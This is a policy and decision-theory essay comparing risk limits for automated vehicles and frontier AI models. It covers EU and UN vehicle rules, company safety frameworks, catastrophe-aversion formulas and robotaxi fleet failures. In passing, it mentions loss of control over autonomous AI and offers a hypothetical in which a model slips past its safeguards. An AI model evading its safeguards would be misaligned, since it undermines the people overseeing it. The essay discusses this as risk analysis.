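# Should catastrophe aversion make limits on frontier AI stricter than limits on automated vehicles?

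## What is the argument, and what limits do automated vehicles and frontier models face today?

Regulators often control a dangerous activity with a risk limit, a rule that sets how likely a harm of a given size may be before the activity must stop. Automated driving systems and frontier models both rely on artificial intelligence (AI), but they now face very different risk limits. An automated driving system is hardware and software that does all the driving, without a human driver, under stated conditions (for example, in a particular city in dry weather). A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, such as the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

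In the European Union, a manufacturer must satisfy a public authority that its automated vehicle adds no risk compared with a human driver before it can sell the vehicle. A company releasing a frontier model in the EU or California mainly has to write down how it manages catastrophic risk, and it largely decides for itself how much risk to accept. Yet the harms feared from frontier models are far larger than a car crash. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives biological weapons made with AI help and the loss of control over autonomous systems as examples of harm that could be irreversible or global. To some people, it therefore seems that frontier models should face the stricter limits.

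### The argument and its rival

Set out in steps, the case for tighter frontier limits runs as follows.

1. The harms of automated vehicles are small and independent. A crash kills one person or a few, and a crash in one city does not make a crash in another city more likely.
2. The harms of frontier models could be huge and correlated. Copies of one model run in many places at once, so a single fault or a single method of misuse could hurt a great many people together.
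3. Harms of that kind either deserve extra weight, beyond what the number of deaths and their probability would give them, or call for special care because nobody can undo them.
4. Rules for different technologies should be consistent: the weightier the harm, the tighter the limit.
5. So the limits on frontier models should be tighter than the limits on automated vehicles.

The first two premises are factual, and either could be partly false. For example, a bad software update might make a whole fleet of cars fail at once. Premise 3 combines two separate claims. One is catastrophe aversion, roughly the view that a thousand deaths in one event are worse than a thousand deaths in a thousand events. The other is about irreversibility and makes no claim about how to count deaths. Stelling and colleagues argue that aviation and other dangerous industries became safer by studying their accidents,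 and that a global or permanent harm removes the chance to do that. Someone could accept this second claim and reject the first as squeamishness about large numbers.

If two rules are inconsistent, changing either one could fix that, so the step from premise 4 to the conclusion assumes that the vehicle limit is about right, or at least no stricter than it should be. The rival argument says the vehicle limit is too strict, because societies tolerate careless or tired human drivers but require a machine to match a careful driver before it may carry a passenger. In a survey by Consumer Reports (2026), 68% of American adults wanted stricter standards for automated vehicles than for ordinary ones. If that strictness comes from unease about machines, it has little to do with the size of the harm, and copying it into the rules for frontier models would repeat a mistake. Showing that the vehicle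 limit is too strict would remove one reason for tightening today's frontier rules, but it would not show that those rules are strict enough.

### What "tighter" could mean

Both sides need some vocabulary from risk analysis, because two activities can be equally dangerous on one measure and very different on another.

Expected deaths are the sum of each possible death toll multiplied by its probability. Suppose a town of 10,000 people is choosing between two factories. The first has ten accidents every year, each of which kills one person. The second has a 1% chance each year of an explosion that kills 1,000 people, and otherwise kills no one. Each factory causes ten expected deaths a year.

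Individual risk is the chance that a particular exposed person dies from the activity in a given period. If all the townspeople are equally exposed, this risk is also the same for both factories, at 1 in 1,000 per year.

Societal risk is the chance that many people die in one event, and analysts describe it by how often events of each size occur. The two factories pose very different societal risks because the first never kills more than one person at a time, while the second kills a tenth of the town about once a century. A rule based only on expected deaths or individual risk would treat them the same.

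These measures matter for the argument because a "tighter" limit could mean fewer accidents or fewer expected deaths. Suppose a regulator allows one expected death a year from accidents of any given size. An accident that kills one person may then happen once a year, and an accident that kills 1,000 people may happen only once in 1,000 years. The larger accident must be 1,000 times rarer even though the regulator has no special aversion to catastrophe, because both limits allow the same number of expected deaths. A catastrophe-averse regulator would require it to be rarer still, perhaps once in 10,000 or 100,000 years. Much of the intuition that disasters must be much rarer than car crashes therefore doesn't depend on premise 3. The premise is needed when someone wants frontier models to cause fewer *expected* deaths than vehicles may cause.

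### The rules for automated vehicles

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted two texts on automated driving with nearly the same content. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) explains that there are two because they fall under separate treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 treaty whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. In those places, an authority approves a vehicle type before sale, and an approval in one member country holds in the others. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 treaty whose members also include the United States, China and Canada. It is a shared technical standard, and a country must write it into national law before it becomes binding there.

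Both texts require a driving system to be free of unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". To show this, the manufacturer runs an audited safety management system, from design through to use on the road, with standing procedures for finding and fixing hazards. It also submits a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. The evidence comes from simulation, closed tracks and public roads. After launch, the manufacturer must keep reporting collisions and other incidents.

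The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the January draft, found no quantitative performance requirements, only qualitative ones such as that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision" (ADS being the driving system). The standard of a careful human driver is also fairly flexible. A proposal for the official guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would treat the driver as a general point of comparison, let manufacturers explain how they apply it, and presume no single method better than another. Consumer Reports objected to the draft because, without objective criteria, neither the manufacturer nor the regulator can check compliance against a hypothetical driver.

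The two texts have less legal force than the news of their adoption suggested. Regulation No. 185 cannot bind anyone before the end of January 2027, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had both texts taking effect in about a month. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, still describes the regulation as a draft, which counts as adopted only if no more than one-fifth of the treaty's members object within six months. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety regulator, explains that after the global technical regulation is adopted, each country starts its own process for taking over all or part of the text, and a country that finds it cannot do so sends the forum a written explanation. Sidley thought it almost certain that the United States would not copy the text into its regulations. American manufacturers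 certify their own vehicles against general safety standards, and in March 2026 there was no federal regulation specific to automated driving. The regulator is now revising its voluntary guidance and will accept comments until 31 July 2027, according to a document listed by GlobalAutoRegs.

The strict vehicle standard in the argument is thus mostly a European one, in place since 2022. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers driverless vehicles in a fixed area, on a fixed route between hubs, or in a car park. Some of its requirements are concrete. In town, for instance, a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. The regulation defines the risk that remains after such tests as unreasonable if it is higher overall than that of a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service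 and situation. The manufacturer proposes acceptance criteria, taking account of accident data, how careful drivers perform and the state of the art. The approval authority then examines the safety case, audits the management system and orders tests.

The well-known figure of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation comes from a footnote to the words "existing accident data". The footnote says that, based on current accident data on buses, coaches, trucks and cars in the EU, this criterion "could be considered" for bringing automated driving systems to market. The next sentence lets the manufacturer use another metric or method if it can show that the risk is not unreasonable. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), a voluntary guide from the Commission's research centre, stresses that the figure is one example of how to use accident data, and that deaths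 per kilometre or per trip might also work. A robotaxi firm could compare its vehicles with taxis, and a maker of driverless trucks could compare them with conventional trucks.

They also criticize the number because it averages over a whole transport system and so fits no particular vehicle or road. The average includes bad drivers as well as careful ones, so a system could meet it and still drive worse than the competent and careful human of the main text. For that reason, they suggest that a manufacturer might choose a more ambitious target. They say the manufacturer may also take into account the particularly low public acceptance of crashes by automated vehicles. That remark slightly supports the rival argument, because public feeling, and not only the size of the harm, would then determine how strict the standard is.

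The $10^{-7}$ criterion allows one death per ten million hours of driving. Someone who rides for 500 hours a year would face a yearly risk of death of at most 1 in 20,000, and the risk could be lower because the criterion also counts deaths of people outside the vehicle. EU rules for driverless vehicles have so far capped registrations at 1,500 a year for each vehicle type. If 1,500 vehicles each drive ten hours a day, they cover about 5.5 million hours a year, and the criterion allows roughly one death every two years. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) has begun to lift that cap, starting with automated parking, but leaves the footnote unchanged. With a million vehicles driving the same hours, the criterion would allow 365 deaths a year.

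The EU figure limits expected deaths per hour, regardless of how the deaths are distributed, and puts no limit on societal risk. A fleet that has 365 separate fatal crashes a year meets it, and so does a fleet that drives perfectly except for a shared fault that kills 3,650 people about once a decade. The vehicle rules therefore don't support an argument for catastrophe aversion.

### The rules for frontier models

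Companies wrote most of the limits that frontier models face. After an international summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve of them published safety frameworks, which describe how they will handle catastrophic risks. These frameworks usually set capability thresholds. Once a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company must add safeguards or hold the model back. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, contrast this with older safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where limits combine the severity of an accident with its likelihood. A capability threshold uses what the model can do as a stand-in for both. A model's capabilities can make a harm possible, but how likely it is also depends on other things, such as who wants to cause it and how well the targets defend themselves.

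In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) collected the wording that three leading companies use for cyberattacks. The versions below are the ones they compared in July 2026.

| Company and framework | What triggers stronger safeguards |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" level | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of software flaws |
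| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" level | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | None; the previous version had said that the exact threshold was not yet clear |

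Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to a risk limit, since expected harm is severity multiplied by probability. But it includes no figure, so two careful people could disagree by a factor of a thousand about when a model crosses it. OpenAI's levels are easier to test, but they don't specify how much harm would follow. The same model could reach OpenAI's "High" level and stay below Google DeepMind's threshold.

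The pattern holds well beyond cyberattacks. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. One criterion was whether the company states its risk tolerance, meaning the maximum risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. Every company scored below 25% on defining its tolerance. The frameworks used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. The scoring is open to dispute because it involves judgement, covers what companies wrote rather than what they do, and follows a template that three of the study's authors had helped to propose. But anyone can check that the quoted thresholds contain no probabilities.

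Legislators have been more exact about severity. According to Anterola and colleagues, California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act both define a catastrophic risk as one that materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than one billion dollars in damage. In California the damage must come from a single incident, so a series of small harms does not count, however large the total. A limit on societal risk would need both a size of accident and a rate, but the state definitions give only the size, and the EU's vehicle figure gives only a rate of deaths.

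California's law mostly requires companies to be open. A large developer must publish its framework, including how it handles models that it uses only internally, and can be fined up to one million dollars each time it violates that framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still legally unclear what would count as a violation. Companies also have an incentive to promise less in their frameworks, because that leaves them with fewer commitments to violate.

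The EU's AI Act places legal obligations on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", its term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. Providers can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires them to send the EU's AI Office a framework that meets certain risk-management criteria. This is closer to the vehicle regime, because a public body receives the framework and can judge it. The two regimes have become more alike since 2 August 2026, when the Act's enforcement powers over these models took effect. The European Commission can now evaluate the models itself, restrict their sale, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But it still has no benchmark for these models equivalent to the human driver for automated vehicles.

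That missing comparison may matter more than the missing number. The vehicle rules work without a binding figure because they have a roughly stable reference point in human driving, which goes back a century and whose deaths governments count. In principle, a carmaker in the EU cannot justify a dangerous car by comparing it with an earlier dangerous one. Frontier companies often speak of marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to some baseline, but Ziosi and colleagues found that they use different baselines. Some compare a new model with human performance or an earlier state of the world, others with their own previous model or a competitor's. If each model is allowed to be slightly worse than the last, total risk can rise a lot without any single release looking unreasonable.

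Could someone turn the capability thresholds into proper risk limits? Anterola and colleagues try. They divide misuse into pathways, such as one type of attacker using one type of attack, and write the expected yearly harm along pathway $j$ as

$$E[H_j] = N_j \times P_j \times h_j$$

where $N_j$ is the number of attempts in a year, $P_j$ the probability that an attempt succeeds, and $h_j$ the average harm of a success. The harm due to AI is the total with AI minus the total without it. To take invented numbers: if criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, succeed 1% of the time and do $2 million of damage with each success, the expected harm is $20 million. If a model lets them double their attempts and succeed 2% of the time, expected harm rises to $80 million, and $60 million of that is the model's contribution. A further multiplier covers how the company releases the model. Downloadable weights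 can push it above the level for ordinary public access, because users can copy the model and strip out its safeguards.

This would give frontier models something like the EU's $10^{-7}$, with the same weakness, because an expected-harm total treats one billion-dollar attack the same as a thousand million-dollar attacks. It also needs inputs that hardly exist yet. The values in the cyber calculation are the researchers' illustrative guesses, and for biological weapons they concluded that the evidence was too limited to support any number.

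## What is catastrophe aversion, and how does it differ from counting expected deaths?

On 11 November 2000, a fire on a mountain train at Kaprun, Austria, killed 155 people, most of them skiers. Austria observed two days of national mourning, and the regional governor called the fire a catastrophe. Few people would use that word for the 976 deaths on Austria's roads that year (SYDOS, *Number of persons killed in road traffic accidents*), although they were more than six times as many. Stefánsson's *Catastrophic Risk*, an introduction to the philosophy of the subject, opens with this contrast but understates it. The article misdates the fire to 2010 and gives 552 road deaths, which is the 2010 figure in NRSO's *Basic road fatalities figures, European Union 2001*.

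Many things could explain why people reacted more strongly to the fire, such as surprise or the horror of being trapped in a tunnel. Testing whether the grouping of deaths matters in itself requires equal totals, so Stefánsson asks whether 155 deaths in one accident are worse than 155 deaths in a hundred road accidents spread over four months. Someone who cares only about the number of deaths must answer no.

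A regulator has to ask this about risks, before anyone has died. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, credit the first formal definition of catastrophe aversion to Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*. In Stefánsson's restatement, a risk is a pair $(p, k)$, meaning a probability $p$ that $k$ people die. The risk $(p, k)$ is more catastrophic than the risk $(p', k')$ if

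$$pk = p'k' \quad \text{and} \quad k > k'.$$

One risk is more catastrophic than another if both have the same expected deaths but the first could kill more people. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths is more catastrophic than one certain death, so a catastrophe-averse person prefers the certain death. The definition holds expected deaths equal because otherwise someone might prefer one risk simply because it kills fewer people on average.

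Suppose that a million automated vehicles each run for 3,000 hours a year and cause deaths at the rate in the EU's footnote, $10^{-7}$ per hour. The fleet then causes 300 expected deaths a year. Suppose also that each fatal crash kills one person and that crashes are independent. Finally, suppose that a frontier model has a 3.7 in 100 million chance each year of killing everyone alive, or about 8.2 billion people. (This probability is chosen to make the totals match and is not an estimate of the danger from AI.) The model also causes about 300 expected deaths a year, but under the definition its risk is far more catastrophic than the fleet's. The number of expected deaths therefore can't justify a tighter limit for the model than for the fleet.

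### Spreading out the possible death tolls

Keeney's pairs allow only two outcomes, $k$ deaths or none, but most real risks have more. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, extend the idea to any list of possible death tolls and their probabilities. Moving some probability from a middling toll to both a higher and a lower one, in proportions that leave the average toll unchanged, produces a list they call more catastrophic than the original. Statisticians call the new list a mean-preserving spread of the original.

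In their example, the US President and Vice President must attend the same ceremony, and each flight has, say, a 1% chance of crashing. If they share a plane, there is a 1% chance that both die and a 99% chance that neither does. If they take separate planes, the chance that both die falls to 0.01%, but the chance that exactly one dies rises to 1.98%. Either way, each traveller faces a 1% risk and expected deaths are 0.02. Sharing a plane is the more catastrophic choice because it moves probability from one death to zero and two deaths. In practice, the two leaders do travel separately.

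Rheinberger and Treich define three attitudes. Catastrophe aversion is a preference for the less spread-out risk, catastrophe acceptance is a preference for the more spread-out one, and catastrophe neutrality is indifference between them. Catastrophe acceptance can seem sensible, as in an example they quote from the economist Thomas Schelling. A family of four must fly, and one of the four available aircraft is defective, but nobody knows which. If they each take a different aircraft, one of them is certain to die and the other three will grieve. If they fly together, there is a one in four chance that they all die, and otherwise they all survive. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases, but Schelling thought the family should fly together.

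The formal version of the definition compares two uncertain death tolls, $d$ and $d'$. The toll $d$ is more catastrophic if

$$E[f(d)] \le E[f(d')]$$

for every concave function $f$, where $E$ means the average over all outcomes and a concave function is one whose graph is straight or bends downwards. An example is $f(d) = -d^2$, which treats each further death as worse than the one before. So if $d$ is more catastrophic than $d'$, everyone who finds each further death at least as bad as the last will consider $d$ at least as bad as $d'$, however steeply their concern rises.

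In the fleet example, the yearly toll hardly varies. If crashes are independent, it would fall between about 265 and 335 in 19 years out of 20. The imagined frontier model would almost certainly kill nobody in a given year, but has a tiny chance of killing everyone. These are the lowest and highest possible tolls, so no risk with 300 expected deaths could have more widely spread outcomes. On this definition, none could be more catastrophic, so if catastrophe aversion matters for any risk, it matters for this one.

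The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a similar comparison with less extreme numbers. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, recommended extra precautions against risks of either kind. In a thought experiment published the next year, which Rheinberger and Treich quote, a government can remove any of three environmental problems at a given cost:

| Problem | Chance that the deaths occur | Deaths if they occur | Expected deaths |
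| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 in a million | 200 million | 200 |
| B | 1 in 2 | 400 | 200 |
| C | Certain | 200 | 200 |

A neutral government would pay the same to remove each of them. Sunstein would give priority to problem A because he thinks losing 200 million people, about two-thirds of the US population at the time, would be much more than a million times as bad for society as losing 200. This could be true even without a special aversion to large death tolls. After losing two-thirds of its people, a country might be unable to feed or govern the rest, and more people would then die. A full count of expected deaths would include them, so problem A would have a higher total than the others. Catastrophe aversion in the strict sense is whatever preference remains after counting all the consequences.

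### Definitions that draw a line

Keeney's definition and its extension rank risks as more or less catastrophic, but they don't classify events as catastrophes. Other definitions do, including one from the philosopher Martin Peterson that Stefánsson describes. Under Peterson's definition, an outcome is a catastrophe for a person or a society if its utility (a measure of how good or bad it is) is at or below some threshold.

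It is hard to decide what counts as one outcome. Suppose a government raises the speed limit and 155 more people die on the roads over the next four months. If these deaths are a single outcome of a single decision, they may fall below the threshold, just as the Kaprun fire does. If they are 155 separate outcomes, none of them comes close to it. The 300 deaths from the automated fleet could likewise be described as 300 small tragedies or as one large result of the decision to approve the fleet. A regulator who wanted to be strict about catastrophes would first have to choose between these descriptions, and the definition provides no way to do so.

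A threshold also fits badly with the standard theory of rational choice, under which people should maximise expected utility, the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. An outcome just below the threshold has slightly more utility than one just above it, but crossing the threshold makes no additional difference. Someone who wants the threshold to matter must use a different rule, such as maximin, which picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, however unlikely that outcome is. Peterson (2002), in *The Limits of Catastrophe Aversion*, set out several requirements for a catastrophe-averse rule and found that they contradict one another. Peterson concluded that "rigid" rules such as maximin should be given up, and considered a less rigid alternative.

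Catastrophe aversion, as Rheinberger and Treich define it, is milder than maximin. It depends on the second-worst and third-worst outcomes as well as the worst, and on how likely each is. It is compatible with maximising expected utility, as long as the utility function gives the thousandth death in an event more weight than the first. The objection to rigid rules therefore doesn't refute premise 3.

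The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner defined a catastrophe as an event that people believe to be very unlikely but that, if it happens, will do harm "so great and sudden as to seem discontinuous with the flow of events" (quoted in Weitzman, 2009, *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*). This definition separates the Kaprun fire, which came as a shock, from the road deaths, which did not. But it would be an awkward basis for AI policy, because someone who thought an AI disaster fairly likely could not call it a catastrophe, and neither could someone who expected the harm to build up over decades.

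The definitions based on equal expected deaths are the most useful for the argument about frontier models, because they isolate what premise 3 adds to a count of expected deaths. But they have a serious limitation. As Stefánsson points out, Keeney's definition requires precise probabilities, which nobody has for the risks from AI. It can show what an attitude to catastrophe would imply if the probabilities were known, but not whether a real AI model is more or less catastrophic than a real fleet of vehicles.

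### Three meanings of "stricter"

A limit on frontier models could be stricter than the limit on vehicles by requiring harmful events to be rarer, by allowing fewer expected deaths, or by making society spend more money to prevent each expected death. People who agree that the limit should be "stricter" may mean different things by the word.

A regulator without catastrophe aversion would still require larger events to be rarer, to keep expected deaths equal. If each technology may cause 300 expected deaths a year, an event that kills 8.2 billion people may happen only about once in 27 million years. Many people would call that limit extremely strict, though it comes only from counting expected deaths.

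A limit can even look stricter by this measure but allow more expected deaths. Ziosi and colleagues cite an aviation rule under which failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. That is a hundred times lower than the EU's figure of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour for automated vehicles. But if an airliner carries 200 people and such a failure kills them all, the aviation rule allows $2 \times 10^{-7}$ expected deaths per flight-hour, twice the vehicle figure. Each passenger's risk is still only one in a billion per hour, much lower than the vehicle figure. The comparison is rough, since the aviation rule is about failures and the vehicle figure is about deaths from any cause.

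If a regulator allows vehicles to cause 300 expected deaths a year but frontier models only 3, it is treating an expected death from a frontier model as a hundred times more important. A catastrophe-averse regulator would have a reason to do this, but a neutral regulator would not do it just because the deaths would happen together.

Differences in cost could also lead to a stricter limit on frontier models. Suppose a neutral government buys any safety measure that costs less than $8 million per expected death prevented. If cheap measures can remove most of the risk from frontier models, the government will keep buying them until few expected deaths remain. If the cost of making vehicles safer rises quickly, it will stop earlier and accept more expected deaths. Frontier models would then face the tighter limit on expected deaths because their risk is cheaper to reduce, even without any catastrophe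 aversion.

Spending more per expected death is the clearest sign of aversion, because comparing spending this way removes this effect of cost. Governments that compare costs and benefits usually multiply expected deaths by the value of a statistical life, the amount they count as the benefit of preventing one expected death. Rheinberger and Treich report that the US Environmental Protection Agency was using about $8 million when they wrote. At that value, removing the whole risk from the fleet is worth $2.4 billion a year, the same as removing it from the imagined frontier model. Rheinberger and Treich conclude that standard cost-benefit analysis is catastrophe neutral.

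A government averse to catastrophe could place a higher monetary value on preventing each death in a large event. Posner did something like this when estimating the benefit of preventing human extinction in the year 2100. Rheinberger and Treich report that he valued each of 12 billion lives at $28 million, a figure deliberately inflated to reflect the horror of extinction, for a total of $336 quadrillion. This is 3.5 times what the agency's $8 million per life would give, but that increase is small compared with the effect of multiplying by 12 billion people.

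### What the exponent does

Analysts often express how averse someone is to catastrophes with a rule that counts an event with $N$ deaths as $N^\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the aversion exponent. If $\alpha$ is above 1, one event with 100 deaths counts for more than 100 events with one death each. If $\alpha$ is 1, they count the same, and if it is below 1, the single large event counts for less. When an event is uncertain, analysts multiply $N^\alpha$ by its probability.

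Now compare two risks with equal expected deaths, where the toll in one is $r$ times larger. The probability of the larger event is $r$ times smaller, so its weight relative to the other is

$$\frac{1}{r} \times r^{\alpha} = r^{\alpha - 1}.$$

The toll in Sunstein's problem A is a million times larger than in problem C. An exponent of 1.2 gives A about 16 times as much weight as C, and an exponent of 2 gives it a million times as much. With an exponent of 0.84, A has only about a ninth of C's weight, so the government should deal with C's 200 certain deaths first. Posner's premium of 3.5 corresponds to an exponent of only about 1.05 because the toll he considers is so large.

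The exponent also settles comparisons that the general definition leaves open. Suppose one plan has an even chance of killing nobody or 20 people. Another is certain to kill 9 people and has a 1 in 200 chance of killing 200 more. Both have ten expected deaths, but neither is a mean-preserving spread of the other, because the first has the lower minimum and the second has the higher maximum. With an exponent of 1.2, the first plan is slightly worse (18.2 against 16.9). With an exponent of 2, the second is worse (299 against 200). Both exponents are catastrophe averse but rank the plans differently, so "society should be averse to catastrophes" is too vague to produce a limit on its own.

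For the fleet, each fatal crash counts as $1^\alpha$, which is 1 whatever the exponent, so the fleet's total weight is 300 a year. Suppose a regulator allowed the event that kills everyone to have the same total weight. Its highest permitted yearly probability $p$ would then satisfy

$$p \times (8.2 \times 10^9)^\alpha = 300.$$

The table gives the solution for four exponents. The exponent 0.84 comes from a survey of choices about road accidents, and the others are for illustration. The last column shows what preventing one expected death from the event would be worth if preventing a single ordinary death is worth $8 million.

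| Exponent $\alpha$ | Highest yearly probability of the event | About once in | Expected deaths per year | Value of preventing one expected death |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.84 | 1.4 in a million | 700,000 years | 11,600 | $210,000 |
| 1 | 3.7 in 100 million | 27 million years | 300 | $8 million |
| 1.2 | 4 in 10 billion | 2.6 billion years | 3 | $770 million |
| 2 | $4.5 \times 10^{-18}$ | 220 quadrillion years | 0.00000004 | $66 quadrillion |

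All four limits are very strict if strictness means how rare the event must be. Even under the catastrophe-accepting exponent of 0.84, the event must be about 200 million times rarer than a fatal crash. But that limit allows almost 40 times as many expected deaths as the fleet causes, so it is the loosest in the table when measured by expected deaths.

Most of the strictness comes from the number of deaths. Going from a crash that kills one person to an event that kills everyone lowers the permitted frequency by a factor of 8.2 billion, or nearly ten powers of ten, even without aversion. Each 0.1 added to the exponent above 1 tightens the limit by roughly another factor of ten, so an exponent of 1.2 adds about two powers of ten. Aversion contributes as much as the number of deaths only when the exponent reaches 2, where the permitted event would come once in about 16 million times the age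 of the universe. No test or calculation could show that a technology meets such a limit, so in practice it would ban anything that might conceivably kill everyone.

The exponent matters much less for smaller events. For an event that kills 50 people, about where California's definition of catastrophic risk begins, the equal-weight rule would allow six a year with an exponent of 1, between two and three a year with an exponent of 1.2, and about one every eight years with an exponent of 2. Applying an exponent from one setting to another is therefore risky. An error of 0.1, which might be too small for a survey to detect, changes the limit by a factor of about 1.5 for an event that kills 50 people and by a factor of ten for one that kills everyone.

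No regulator uses this equal-weight rule, and it would be a poor one to adopt unchanged. Few people would tolerate six AI disasters a year, each killing 50 people, just because cars kill 300. Under the rule, the fleet's 300 deaths are treated as acceptable, the benefits of both technologies are left out, and a single kind of event can use up the whole allowance. Only people alive now are counted, although extinction would also prevent all later generations. The rule is useful for showing how much of a limit comes from the size of the harm and how much from the attitude to catastrophe.

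Some risk analysts think the exponent is a mistake. Høj, an engineering consultant, works out what it implies in money in a set of slides, *F-N Criterion lines*, starting from 7 million Swiss francs for a single death. With an exponent of 2, an accident that kills 1,000 people counts as about 7 trillion francs, or 7 billion per death. With an exponent of 3, it counts as about 7,000 trillion francs, while the whole world produces less than 100 trillion a year. Høj recommends working out the indirect consequences of large accidents and counting those directly. If a disaster would close an industry or bring down a government, an analyst can estimate that harm without assuming it grows as a power of the number of deaths.

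Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, had gone further and rejected every formula based on the number of deaths alone. They argued that an accident matters partly as a signal of future trouble, so one that does little direct harm can have immense consequences if it makes people expect more and worse accidents. For example, an AI model might slip past its safeguards and harm nobody, but in a way that would work on every other model built like it. For any exponent above zero, $N^\alpha$ gives this incident a weight of zero. A train crash that killed 30 people through a well-understood fault would get a larger weight, although engineers might learn nothing new from it.

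## Are vehicle harms really small and independent, and frontier harms really large and correlated?

Vehicles that run the same software can fail together, and most of the harm that frontier models have caused so far is small. The comparison between the automated fleet and the imagined frontier model simplified this by assuming that the fleet's crashes were independent and that the model could do harm only by killing everyone at once.

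### What correlation does to a death toll

Suppose each of $N$ vehicles has a probability $p$ of killing one person in a year. The expected toll is $Np$, whether or not the crashes have anything to do with each other. What changes is the variance, which measures how far the toll tends to stray from its average. The variance of a sum is the variance of each part plus the covariance of every pair of parts. Each vehicle contributes $p(1-p)$. Each of the $N(N-1)$ ordered pairs contributes $\rho p(1-p)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between two vehicles (0 if their crashes are independent, 1 if they always crash in the same years). The total is

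$$Np(1-p)[1+(N-1)\rho].$$

The fleet from the earlier example has a million vehicles and 300 expected deaths a year, so $p$ is 0.0003. If crashes are independent, the variance is about 300 and the standard deviation, its square root, is about 17. If $\rho$ is 0.001, the bracket grows from 1 to about 1,001 and the standard deviation rises to about 548, while the average stays at 300.

With a correlation of 0.001, if one vehicle has a fatal crash, the chance that any other given vehicle has one in the same year rises from 3 in 10,000 to 13 in 10,000. This effect is too small to notice by watching two cars, but it adds up across the half a trillion pairs in a fleet of a million.

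The toll can't fall below zero, so a standard deviation of 548 around an average of 300 has to come from a few very bad years, but the formula doesn't determine how bad they are. A fleet that kills about 245 people in each of 99 years out of 100 and about 5,750 in the other year has this average and this correlation. So does a fleet that kills about 295 people in nearly every year and 55,000 once in 10,000 years. The correlation between failures therefore doesn't determine how large the worst one is, and the argument about frontier models needs evidence on both.

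### When robotaxis fail together

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than a hundred robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped at the same time in the middle of roads across Wuhan, China. Some stopped on overpasses, and passengers were trapped for up to two hours (Gioino 2026). Caixin Global (2026) reported that there were minor collisions but no injuries, and that the police suspected a system failure. It also reported that the city had over 1,000 of the vehicles, so roughly a tenth of the local fleet failed at once.

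A failure can also begin outside the cars. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Robotaxis from Waymo, the largest American operator, treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes wait for a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo (2026) told the state regulator that 829 of its vehicles drove in the affected area that day. From about 5 p.m. they sent far more requests than usual, some waited at junctions for answers, and at about 5:55 p.m. the company suspended its service. The cars all relied on the same group of remote workers, who could not answer every request, so the service was disrupted even though the cars had not malfunctioned in the ordinary sense.

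Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, and in more than 96% of them the car eventually drove on by itself. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, which seems to confuse the number of stops with the number of cars. It also reported at least 63 manual retrievals, an ambulance delayed for 40 minutes, and firefighters blocked on their way to two fires. Neither Waymo nor SFCTA reported an injury. Stalls like these could be much worse during an earthquake, a danger that Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raised two days later.

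Recalls are a different kind of evidence because they show how widely a fault is shared before it has done much damage. The table covers four of Waymo's recalls in 2026. Its figures come from two NHTSA filings, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and from Rivers' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

| Recall | Fault | Vehicles | Events described |
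| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May | Slowing but not stopping for deep water on faster roads | 3,791 | 1, with nobody in the car |
| July | Driving at speed into freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 13 on three days in April and May |
| November | Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | 11, with no collisions or injuries |
| November | Not staying stopped for police hand signals | 4,488 | No count given |

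According to both federal filings, an estimated 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect. Yet only a few cars failed at a time, because the fault appeared only in certain places. On 18 May, seven cars drove into freeway construction in the San Francisco Bay Area while the rest of the fleet was elsewhere. A shared defect causes a mass failure only if something triggers it in many vehicles at once, which a blackout can do but roadworks usually can't.

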